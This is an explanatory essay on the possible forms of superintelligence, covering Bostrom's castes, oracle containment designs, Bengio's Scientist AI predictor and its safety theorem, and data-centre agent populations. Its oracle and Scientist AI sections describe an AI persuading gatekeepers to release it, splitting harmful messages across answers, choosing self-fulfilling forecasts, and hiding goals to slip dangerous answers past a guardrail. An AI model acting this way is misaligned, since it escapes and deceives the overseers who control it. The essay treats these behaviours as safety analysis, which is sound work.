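# What form a superintelligence would take: question-answerer, population of agents, robot, or a small team's hidden project

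## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. No such system exists yet. People who take the prospect seriously argue more about when one might arrive than about what form it would take. Some picture a program that only answers questions. Others picture a workforce of software agents in data centres, a robot, or a laboratory that runs itself. A few worry that a small team could build one on modest hardware before anyone notices. The form matters for policy, because an inspection regime for large data centres would miss a system that fits in a garage, and a ban on autonomous robots would not affect one that works entirely through text.

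The pictures also overlap more than they seem to, because one very able AI system could fit all four at the same time. A chemist could type questions into a chat window and read its replies while a software firm has a thousand copies of it writing and testing code as a team. The same system could steer a warehouse robot using cameras and motors, and somebody could have the file that contains it on a computer at home.

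They can all be true because each answers a different question. The chat window limits what the system may output to text for a person to read. The system may or may not also pursue goals, since a program could pick its answers for their effect on the reader. The thousand copies concern number, and the robot concerns embodiment, which means having sensors and moving parts through which a system learns from and acts on the physical world. The file at home concerns how large a builder has to be and how visible the work is to everyone else. So "form" covers at least five questions: what the system may output, whether it pursues goals, whether it has a body, whether there is one or many, and how large and visible its builder is. An answer to one rarely settles another, since a robot could wait for orders and a thousand copies might only answer questions.

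The form a superintelligence would take is a separate question from how engineers would build it. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, listed several routes in an article for The Conversation: borrowing principles from the brain, working from mathematics, using massive computing power in place of insight, and scanning a human brain to run it as software. Any of these routes could lead to a question-answerer or a robot.

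### What a present-day system consists of

The imagined system is less exotic than it sounds, because today's AI products already come apart into the same pieces.

The core component is a trained model. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how developers currently make one. They take a large neural network, have it predict human-written text, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Then they tune it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Over the past year, this later tuning has started to use as much compute as the initial text prediction, or more. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The result of training is a large file of numbers that stay fixed, however many people use the model.

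A file does nothing until a computer runs it. Each running copy is an instance, and thousands of instances can run at once from the same file, each with its own conversation or task. An operator can also save an instance with everything it has learned on the job, pause it, restart it elsewhere, or start a hundred more that all remember the same work. Genewein and colleagues consider this ability to copy one of the basic advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and of those advantages it most complicates the ordinary ways of counting minds.

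A language model by itself takes in text or images and puts out text. A scaffold is ordinary code around the model that lets it do more. The scaffold sends the model a task and checks the output for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to run a search, run a program or save a note. It carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, possibly many times. A model in such a loop is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. The same model can therefore answer questions in a chat window and also run a firm's servers, and much of the difference is in the code outside the model.

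All this happens in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, while the customer sees a window on a laptop. A developer pays a very large sum once for the compute to train a model, and someone pays a much smaller amount each time the model runs. A person with far too little hardware to train a model may therefore still be able to run one that somebody else trained, which is why the file on the hobbyist's computer is not absurd. Estimates of how much compute a superintelligence would need, for training or for running, differ enormously.

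Product names correspond only loosely to these parts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Customers pay $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

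One project from November 2026 shows how a model, its instances and a scaffold fit together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formal proof is one that a computer can check line by line. The agents were 1,000 instances of one model, and the scaffold consisted of general tools, a shared database and layers of safety controls. Anthropic says the formalisation took 30 hours.

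Other results from the strongest systems of late 2026 are as striking. Anthropic reports that its new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in testing and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Genewein and colleagues list work from several developers:

- a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time
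- a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer
- the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks
- the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches

They also report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for human-level general intelligence. The missing capabilities they name include learning that continues after training and robust decision-making in interactive environments.

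### How high the bar stands

A definition of superintelligence now has to address whether the Fermat project was the work of one AI system or of a thousand, a question older definitions did not have to address. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared the machine with the best human brains, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations.

They first define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is far above that. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Even with ten thousand people, that means beating 100,000 years of expert labour within about one year.

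The date is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a threshold based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem, which experts with 2010 technology and a ten-year deadline could not do. The paper also discusses a stricter test, under which a system qualifies once a large group of human helpers adds nothing to its results. This test was rejected, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role, when they would still have to direct the system towards outputs that people value.

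The breadth of a system's abilities matters as much as their level. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each excels in only one domain. The mathematical results of 2026 don't qualify for the same reason. A machine that proves a long-open conjecture has arguably beaten a research field on that problem, but the definition requires it to do so across virtually every domain of human activity.

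Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances that work in parallel, as language models already do. They set a high threshold to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, which is hard for programs because they lack the obvious boundaries that people have. Instances of one file share every parameter, can copy whole memories to each other, and can pool the adjustments by which they learn. One could defend calling a thousand such instances one mind, a thousand minds, or something in between. If the threshold were the ability of a single human, the verdict might depend on that choice, because each instance could fall short while the thousand together exceeded it. With the threshold at the level of a large human organisation, the comparison is between groups, and nobody has to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

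By this definition, millions or billions of instances, each at human level but running far faster than a person, would probably count as a superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue otherwise. So a superintelligence need not contain any single part that is cleverer than its users. In a footnote, they grant that an AI's "form factor" (its body or interface) will matter greatly, but they leave it, along with progress in robotics, outside the report's scope.

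### Bostrom's two classifications

Bostrom's book sorts superintelligences in two ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, summarises one of them, which is based on how a system surpasses people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, like a clerk who finishes a week's paperwork in a morning. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, as the staff of a company do, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do intellectual work that no number of chimpanzees could.

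In the notes' baking analogy, a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The notes also include a fair doubt about whether the collective kind is separate, because extra minds look like a way to be faster or better.

Speed and numbers help with different tasks. A person who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives do well when a job splits into parts that can be done at the same time, but their members have to spend effort communicating. Customers can already buy both speed and numbers on a small scale. Anthropic charges double for a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast, and customers can also run more instances. According to the notes, Bostrom thinks the three kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning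 the tasks each handles well as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually lead to the others.

His other classification concerns what a system does with its intelligence and how far people stay in charge. He calls the types castes.

- An **oracle** only answers questions. Bostrom's example of a narrow one is the pocket calculator.
- A **genie** carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, as an industrial robot does.
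- A **sovereign** acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may lie far off. An automated trading system is a modest case.
- A **tool** has no goal-directed behaviour in its design. A route planner scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to somebody else.

The examples of genies and sovereigns come from a reader's comment on *Superintelligence 15*, the same group's notes on the relevant chapter. *Superintelligence 15* itself says that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is. The term would cover an AI that worked an office job and caused no trouble, and it would cover any human if humans were artificial.

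The castes overlap. An oracle might be a tool with no goals, or an agent with goals of its own that can act on them only through its answers. Scientist AI, a proposal for a model that only estimates how probable statements are, is a recent attempt at the first kind. A genie given a broad enough command is close to a sovereign, since the command leaves nearly everything to the machine. Bostrom holds that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so that they differ less in ultimate ability than in how people would try to control them. *Superintelligence 15* reduces the scheme to two axes: how far the system acts on its own preferences, and how much say humans continue to have.

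The two schemes cover only some of the five questions. The castes deal with output and goals, and the collective kind bears on whether there is one system or many. Neither scheme addresses whether the system has a body, or how large and visible its builder is. *Superintelligence 5* similarly remarks that Bostrom's first list is really about ways of being better, and that "forms" could vary along many other lines.

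### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

This discussion assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) disagrees in *The AI Cargo Cult*, arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla, which nobody can do. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind that exceed people in some respects, but none that exceeds them in all, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a machine built to do everything performs worse than specialised ones.

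*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), replies directly to this argument. It accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that the conclusion follows, because one agent can be better than another on every dimension even if the dimensions share no common scale. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author, because the professional is better at each of these skills.

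That answers the "meaningless" charge, but not Kelly's prediction that no machine will be superior in every area. His argument from trade-offs seems to use the wrong comparison. Superintelligence is measured against human experts, and a general system could lose to a specialised program in every niche and still beat the humans. If Kelly is right that specialists always win, the most likely superintelligence would be a collective of different systems.

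A commenter on the CITP post made the better objection that intelligence, unlike playing centre field, has no agreed list of component skills. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over tasks instead of abilities. They borrow the Legg–Hutter score, which defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They treat the score as a guide, not a test, and accept that real systems may have jagged profiles, strong at some tasks and weak at others. A rough average is enough here, because if a system beats large groups of experts at virtually everything, the weighting of tasks will hardly affect whether it counts as superintelligent.

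The evidence leans towards machine abilities rising together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 standard tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, and of 0.68 between tests from different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight tests were positive. On a set of four tests, however, the share of variation explained by one factor fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. The later group contains only four models, so this is only weak evidence of specialisation.

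Epoch AI's post offers two explanations for the pattern, with different implications for who could build a superintelligence. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or developers may be paying for each ability separately, with special training data for every trade, because customers want them all. The post takes the second component in its data as slight evidence that developers are paying separately. Anthropic's models do well at acting over many steps and less well at advanced mathematics, which roughly matches where the company has put its effort. If developers are paying separately, general ability requires buying a very long list of individual abilities, and a small team with one clever idea would have a much harder time than a large company.

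## A superintelligence that only answers questions

If developers build abilities one at a time, they could leave out the ability to act. The result would be what Bostrom calls an oracle. Its users would type a question, read the answer and decide for themselves what to do.

There is a good case for building a superintelligence that only answers questions, because most of what people hope to gain from one is knowledge. It could write down the structure of a drug, the design of a reactor or the proof of a theorem, and existing laboratories, engineers and mathematicians could test and use the results. Leaving that work to people is slower, but they can check each answer and decide whether to use it before it has any effect, which they couldn't do if the system acted on its own.

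Another argument for a system that only answers questions is that it would have no motive to lie. People usually lie to get something, and a system with no goals, body or money would have nothing to gain, so its users would only have to worry about honest mistakes. This argument depends heavily on the system having no goals, and most research on oracles concerns whether anyone can build such a system.

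### Why a box is not enough

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still dangerous. Armstrong's follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasons more briefly.

Oracles might be safer for two reasons. First, an AI with access to a factory has many ways to escape control, while a sealed machine that only exchanges text with people has far fewer. Second, people with opposed values could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong argues that a description of human values would be very long, so a design that can leave them out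 should be much easier to get right.

An oracle's answers could themselves be dangerous, because an oracle with goals could pursue them by persuading its readers. Armstrong cites five games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and other people played the gatekeeper, with a $10 reward for keeping him in. He talked his way out in three of them. Five informal games are weak evidence of how trained staff would behave, but a superintelligence might also be more persuasive than a human. It could offer each gatekeeper an end to poverty or disease, or hand over a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw. It might not need to persuade anyone if the economy came to depend so heavily on its answers that nobody dared to switch it off.

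Armstrong considers many precautions and trusts the crude ones most, because an AI might hack an advanced lock but cannot break down a wall without limbs. Operators could also reset the oracle after every question, or put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one.

Another precaution is to check answers at random. Suppose the operators ask only questions that they could eventually answer themselves, and they check a thousand replies chosen at random after the oracle has given them. If they find no false answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of false answers is below about 0.3%. This is useful, but it rules out questions that people could never answer alone, and a single lie at the right moment might still be enough to defeat the precaution. Armstrong thought that people already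 understand confinement fairly well and that checks are too uncertain to rely on. He expected research to gain most from work on motivation, which aims for an oracle with no reason to cheat.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle rewarded for accuracy can still influence the events it predicts, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this year. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes 90%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 90% chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, so by choosing between them the oracle also chooses how likely the bank is to fail.

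The way developers score accuracy may then determine whether the bank fails. A common method penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When an accurate forecast gives a probability p, the average penalty is p × (1 − p), so the scoring favours whichever future is easier to predict. The penalty is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so this oracle would publish 5%. But if the panic were worse, so that a forecast of 99% produced a 99% chance of failure, the average penalty for that forecast would be only 0.0099, and the same oracle would score better by publishing it and starting the run.

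Nobody in this story gave the oracle a harmful goal, and it never said anything false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that people who ask about future risks usually want a warning that leads someone to prevent what it describes, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling forecast.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs and tests them against a deliberately pessimistic assumption. It supposes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one message it could send would get it released, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Under these conditions, an ordinary oracle would send that message.

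Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for doing so. It works in four steps:

1. The operators ask for some measurable quantity, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer that nobody has yet seen.
2. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do the operators read the answer.
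4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. S is a proper scoring rule (for example, the squared penalty), meaning that an answer equal to the expected value gets the best average score. Since the oracle is rewarded only after an erasure, its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer cannot influence depositors or anyone else. The oracle also gets no reward for a message that persuades the operators to release it, because they would read the message only after the oracle had shut down with a reward of zero.

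This solves the problem in the bank example. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if no forecast is published. In the cases that count for the reward, a forecast of 90% causes no run, so its average penalty is about 0.77, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%. The oracle therefore answers 5%, and depositors stay calm when the operators publish that number.

The published forecast in this example is accurate only because publishing 5% happens to leave the risk at 5%. If the bank's risk without a forecast were 30%, and a published 30% frightened depositors, the oracle would still answer 30% and the real risk would be higher. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of gap in a small experiment, in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus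 60% of the predicted profit if people did. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but an oracle that searched for such forecasts would again be choosing outcomes.

The design also restricts what people can ask. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if somebody runs the trial after an erasure, so that the automatic judge has a result to compare with the answer. The operators must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could predict that they would read the second one's answer. The automatic judge must also be impossible to manipulate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in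 the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but keeps the answers short. The operators list the permitted replies and make sure none could lead to the oracle's escape. In the extreme case, the only replies are "yes" and "no". For more expressive answers, the operators estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. If the oracle has to pick from a list of companies the one whose shares will do best next week, its reward could fall in even steps from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

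Each question has to be a closed episode, so that the oracle cares only about its reward for that question. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across several harmless-looking replies. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. Suppose the operators consider five bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they cannot verify the first five bits separately, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message.

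Limiting the oracle to short answers does not protect the bank, since even "yes, it will fail" could start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this design for questions whose best answer stays the same after it is published. Short answers also sharply limit what people can learn. Five bits can identify the best of 32 candidate drugs but cannot describe a new one, and new knowledge was the main reason for wanting an oracle.

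### Scientist AI

Both of these designs start from a system that would manipulate people if it had an incentive to, and they try to remove the incentive. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, instead wants to train a system that has no preferences about the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both components account for their own uncertainty.

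Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI could help human researchers, check the actions that less trustworthy AI agents propose, and help people build still smarter systems safely. Its developers could also ask it to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence, much as with the counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the system closer to that solution. In current systems, by contrast, they see evidence that more training makes deception more likely.

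That paper made its argument without equations. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented a mathematical case for the system's central part, a predictor. This is a model trained only to estimate how probable statements are, with no reward for the effects of its estimates.

A language model that learns to continue human text also learns to continue text in which people flatter, scheme or try to save themselves. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label every training record to separate "someone claimed X" from "X". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as something a named source said at a certain time. For example, if the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the data would record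 as true that the Society wrote this, but the predictor could still give the claim itself a probability near zero.

The procedure trains the predictor to treat the truth of a claim as one possible reason someone made it. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain hundreds of reports about it, so a predictor that infers the fact should explain the data better than one that only learns what people say. Users can then ask for the probability of X rather than what a person would say about X. The idea is attractive, but Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the labelling without supplying a finished algorithm. They also assume that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to subjects with few recorded facts, and most text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of claims.

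The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior over a very wide range of possible causal models of the world. Models with shorter descriptions start with more weight, and each model is then reweighted by how well it explains a fixed set of data. The posterior's answer to any question is the weighted average of the models' answers. If only two models were left, with weights of 75% and 25%, and they put the probability of an event at 80% and 10%, the answer would be 62.5%. The training error is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior weights and the data, and never on what the answers might achieve. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

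### Training that ignores consequences

Today's chatbots learn partly from people's approval of their answers, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The rule also excludes some practices that look harmless, such as releasing three versions of a predictor and keeping the one that made the most accurate forecasts in the field. That version might have been the most accurate because its forecasts of bank failures frightened depositors into withdrawing their money, which caused the failures. Developers must instead choose between versions using only the fixed data, though they may record later events and add them to the data for a new training run.

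The paper expresses this mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping their labels should make no difference to the training. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a number line at random, and the published forecasts shift the odds of each step. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot pull the marker towards +10 without pulling it equally towards −10, so it cannot favour one side. It could still pull the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection is limited by how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

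A predictor that ignores consequences in training can still predict them, including those of its own published answers, so the bank problem returns when an answer is published. The paper's consistency condition requires that a published forecast remain the predictor's forecast after accounting for the effect of publication. In the bank example, 5% and 90% both meet this condition. The scaffold must choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, which selects 5%. The counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by predicting what would happen without the forecast. Scientist AI makes the choice openly, so it can publish accurate forecasts even when they change the outcome, but someone has to specify what counts as harm.

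The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which can withhold an answer. For each proposed answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it does not. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it does not. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a threshold, α, the system withholds it. In the bank example, let the harm be the bank's failure, which has a 5% chance if the system releases no forecast. Releasing the 90% forecast raises that chance to 90% and the log-odds from −2.94 to 2.20, an increase of 5.14. Releasing the 5% forecast leaves the log-odds unchanged. Any α above zero and up to 5.14 would therefore block the 90% forecast and allow the 5% forecast.

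This works only if the predictor's estimates of harm are honest. A predictor with a hidden aim could get dangerous answers past the guardrail by reporting that they were safe.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper addresses that possibility. Training is partly random, so the same recipe could produce many different predictors, and the theorem limits the probability of getting a dangerous one. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a ceiling on how much the system, with its guardrail, may raise the log-odds of that event over its whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if it exceeds that ceiling.

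The proof sorts predictors into bands with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

No band has a dangerous share above C × R, so the overall probability, which is an average over the bands, cannot exceed C × R either. The usefulness of this bound depends on how small C and R are. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If training multiplied it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

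The claim that C × R is small rests on several assumptions. The harm must require many coordinated errors, because otherwise dangerous predictors would be common. Training must be consequence-invariant, so that nothing in it steers towards those predictors. Nobody can have rigged the data or the prior weights. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the ideal posterior stays under the ceiling when it runs behind the guardrail. Checking each answer does not guarantee this, because many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total.

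Another limit is that the definition of danger uses the posterior's estimate of harm, because nobody has access to the true probabilities. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that causes it can count as safe.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The paper illustrates the argument for a small R with a mental-health chatbot that uses the predictor as its guardrail. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users takes 100 harmful turns of conversation with each. To allow this, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said more generally that predictors that behave as agents fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible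 predictors.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ holds only if the 10,000 errors are independent, and a single flaw could produce all of them. A predictor that has learned to treat slow, flattering manipulation as harmless will let it through on every turn and for every user, and the share of predictors with that flaw could be closer to one in a hundred than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also require training to give real weight to the questions that the guardrail asks, so that a systematic blind spot there would show up as training error. This helps if the training questions resemble the ones that matter later.

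A harder version of the objection concerns inner optimisers, unintended goal-seeking processes that could form inside a network during training. Such a process might answer well during training and pursue its own aim afterwards. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors must form a coordinated pattern whatever causes them, and that such patterns are rare among predictors with equal training error.

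That reply relies on a count of possible behaviours, but the worry is about how easily a network can produce them. A goal is a compact way to coordinate thousands of answers. If training tends to find compact solutions, dangerous predictors could be far more common than the count suggests. The absence of a reward for harm makes this less likely, which is a real advantage over current training methods, but does not rule it out. An appendix to the paper acknowledges a related point: dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary greatly with little effect on its training error.

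Experiments could partly test the claim that R is small. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by training error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, and nobody can compute R or C directly for a realistic system. Bengio and colleagues call the claim a conjecture supported by a structural argument, and that description seems right. They also offer a weaker result that does not assume R is small. With enough compute, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and inherits its safety, though nobody knows how much compute is enough.

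A model may also fail to report what it has learned, and researchers call the problem of getting it to do so eliciting latent knowledge. In his talk, Bengio claimed that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. In the 2026 paper, the predictor explains its answers in plain sentences and assigns each sentence a probability. A smooth but false explanation should then conflict with its other estimates. This check would miss knowledge that the network cannot put into words, and the paper claims only a partial solution.

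### Objections to the idea as a whole

Other critics doubt that such a system would be safe or useful even if it worked. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 proposal, describes a hypothetical user who asks how to cure cancer. The best answer might include building an AI agent to do the research, and a user who followed it would create the danger the oracle was meant to avoid. The guardrail could withhold this answer if the designers had listed that danger among the harms. If they had not, the oracle's honesty would not prevent the harm, because the answer would be true.

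The post also argues that nobody can learn causes from observation alone. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both, and the usual way to find out is to intervene. One commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, so an AI could learn a lot from their language. The post's author answered that such a system would index human knowledge rather than do science. This seems too strong, because records of medical trials and laboratory experiments are records of interventions, even if someone else carried them out. The 2026 paper also allows the scaffold to run searches and use tools, as long as the results are used only to improve the current answer. A predictor could learn causes this way, although it would depend on others to run any new experiments it needed.

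Another complaint in the post is that a system that does not explore will always lag behind rivals that do. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that his approach requires changes only to the training objective and the way developers process the data. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Bengio thinks the new design need not cost more. Wiblin also reports critics' reply that the leading companies advance so fast and spend so much that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. That worry is more serious because the safety case in the 2026 paper does not allow developers to start from an existing language model, so they would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

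Even a complete success would leave several dangers in place. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language summary from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says that the argument addresses one risk, a predictor that develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse of honest answers. A predictor with no ill intent could correctly tell someone the most effective way to attack a power grid, unless the guardrail withheld the answer. The argument also does not cover one-off honest mistakes, which could be disastrous if a single wrong answer were enough to cause the harm. The 2026 paper also leaves out questions that an attacker has designed to fool the system and groups of predictors that interact.

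The argument also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, and demand for those is strong. A scaffold can get a plan from an untrusted agent, use the predictor to judge whether the plan is safe, and then carry it out. The system as a whole would then be acting, even though the predictor still only answered questions.

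## Many agents running in data centres

The leading AI companies are mostly building systems that act, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. They envision superintelligence as a workforce of software agents that can do anything a person could do on a computer.

In one account of where this workforce would come from, a company trains a single model and runs millions of instances of it. In the other, AI systems from many developers trade and divide up work until the network as a whole has abilities that nobody designed.

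### One model, millions of workers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the first account its slogan, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the full definition. The model he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it can operate laboratory equipment or robots remotely. It can independently complete tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.

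Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same machines to run a population of copies. Amodei expects millions, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. They could do unrelated jobs or collaborate, and some groups might be trained further for particular tasks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that such a system is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed patterns in how models improve as developers add compute. Amodei sells these models, so he is not a neutral forecaster, but his description is specific enough to compare with the definition of superintelligence.

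That definition requires doing within about one year what ten thousand experts do in ten years, which is 100,000 years of work. A million instances running at ten times human speed do ten million years of thinking per year, so they would finish in under four days if the work divided perfectly.

Real work doesn't divide perfectly, because some steps have to wait for others. If the longest chain of dependent steps took the human experts the full ten years, adding copies would not shorten it. Copies that think ten times as fast would finish it in one year, which only just meets the requirement, and copies a hundred times as fast would need about five weeks. The country of geniuses therefore depends on speed at least as much as on the number of copies. Neither helps while the copies wait for an experiment to finish, and Amodei grants that the physical world and slow software could hold the system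 back.

### What a digital workforce can do that a human one cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more compute. The easiest way to see why they matter is to ask what the owner of one agent that does the work of one good engineer could do next.

The owner of an AI system could copy it. A firm that wants twenty times as many human engineers has to find them or spend years training them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They point out that a company could probably increase its number of artificial researchers twentyfold within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. A company could also put one instance through many lifetimes of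 simulated practice in a speciality, run as many copies of it as needed, and halt them afterwards without losing anything.

The owner could also use more compute to let an instance take its steps faster or explore several lines of thought at once, although the returns may diminish.

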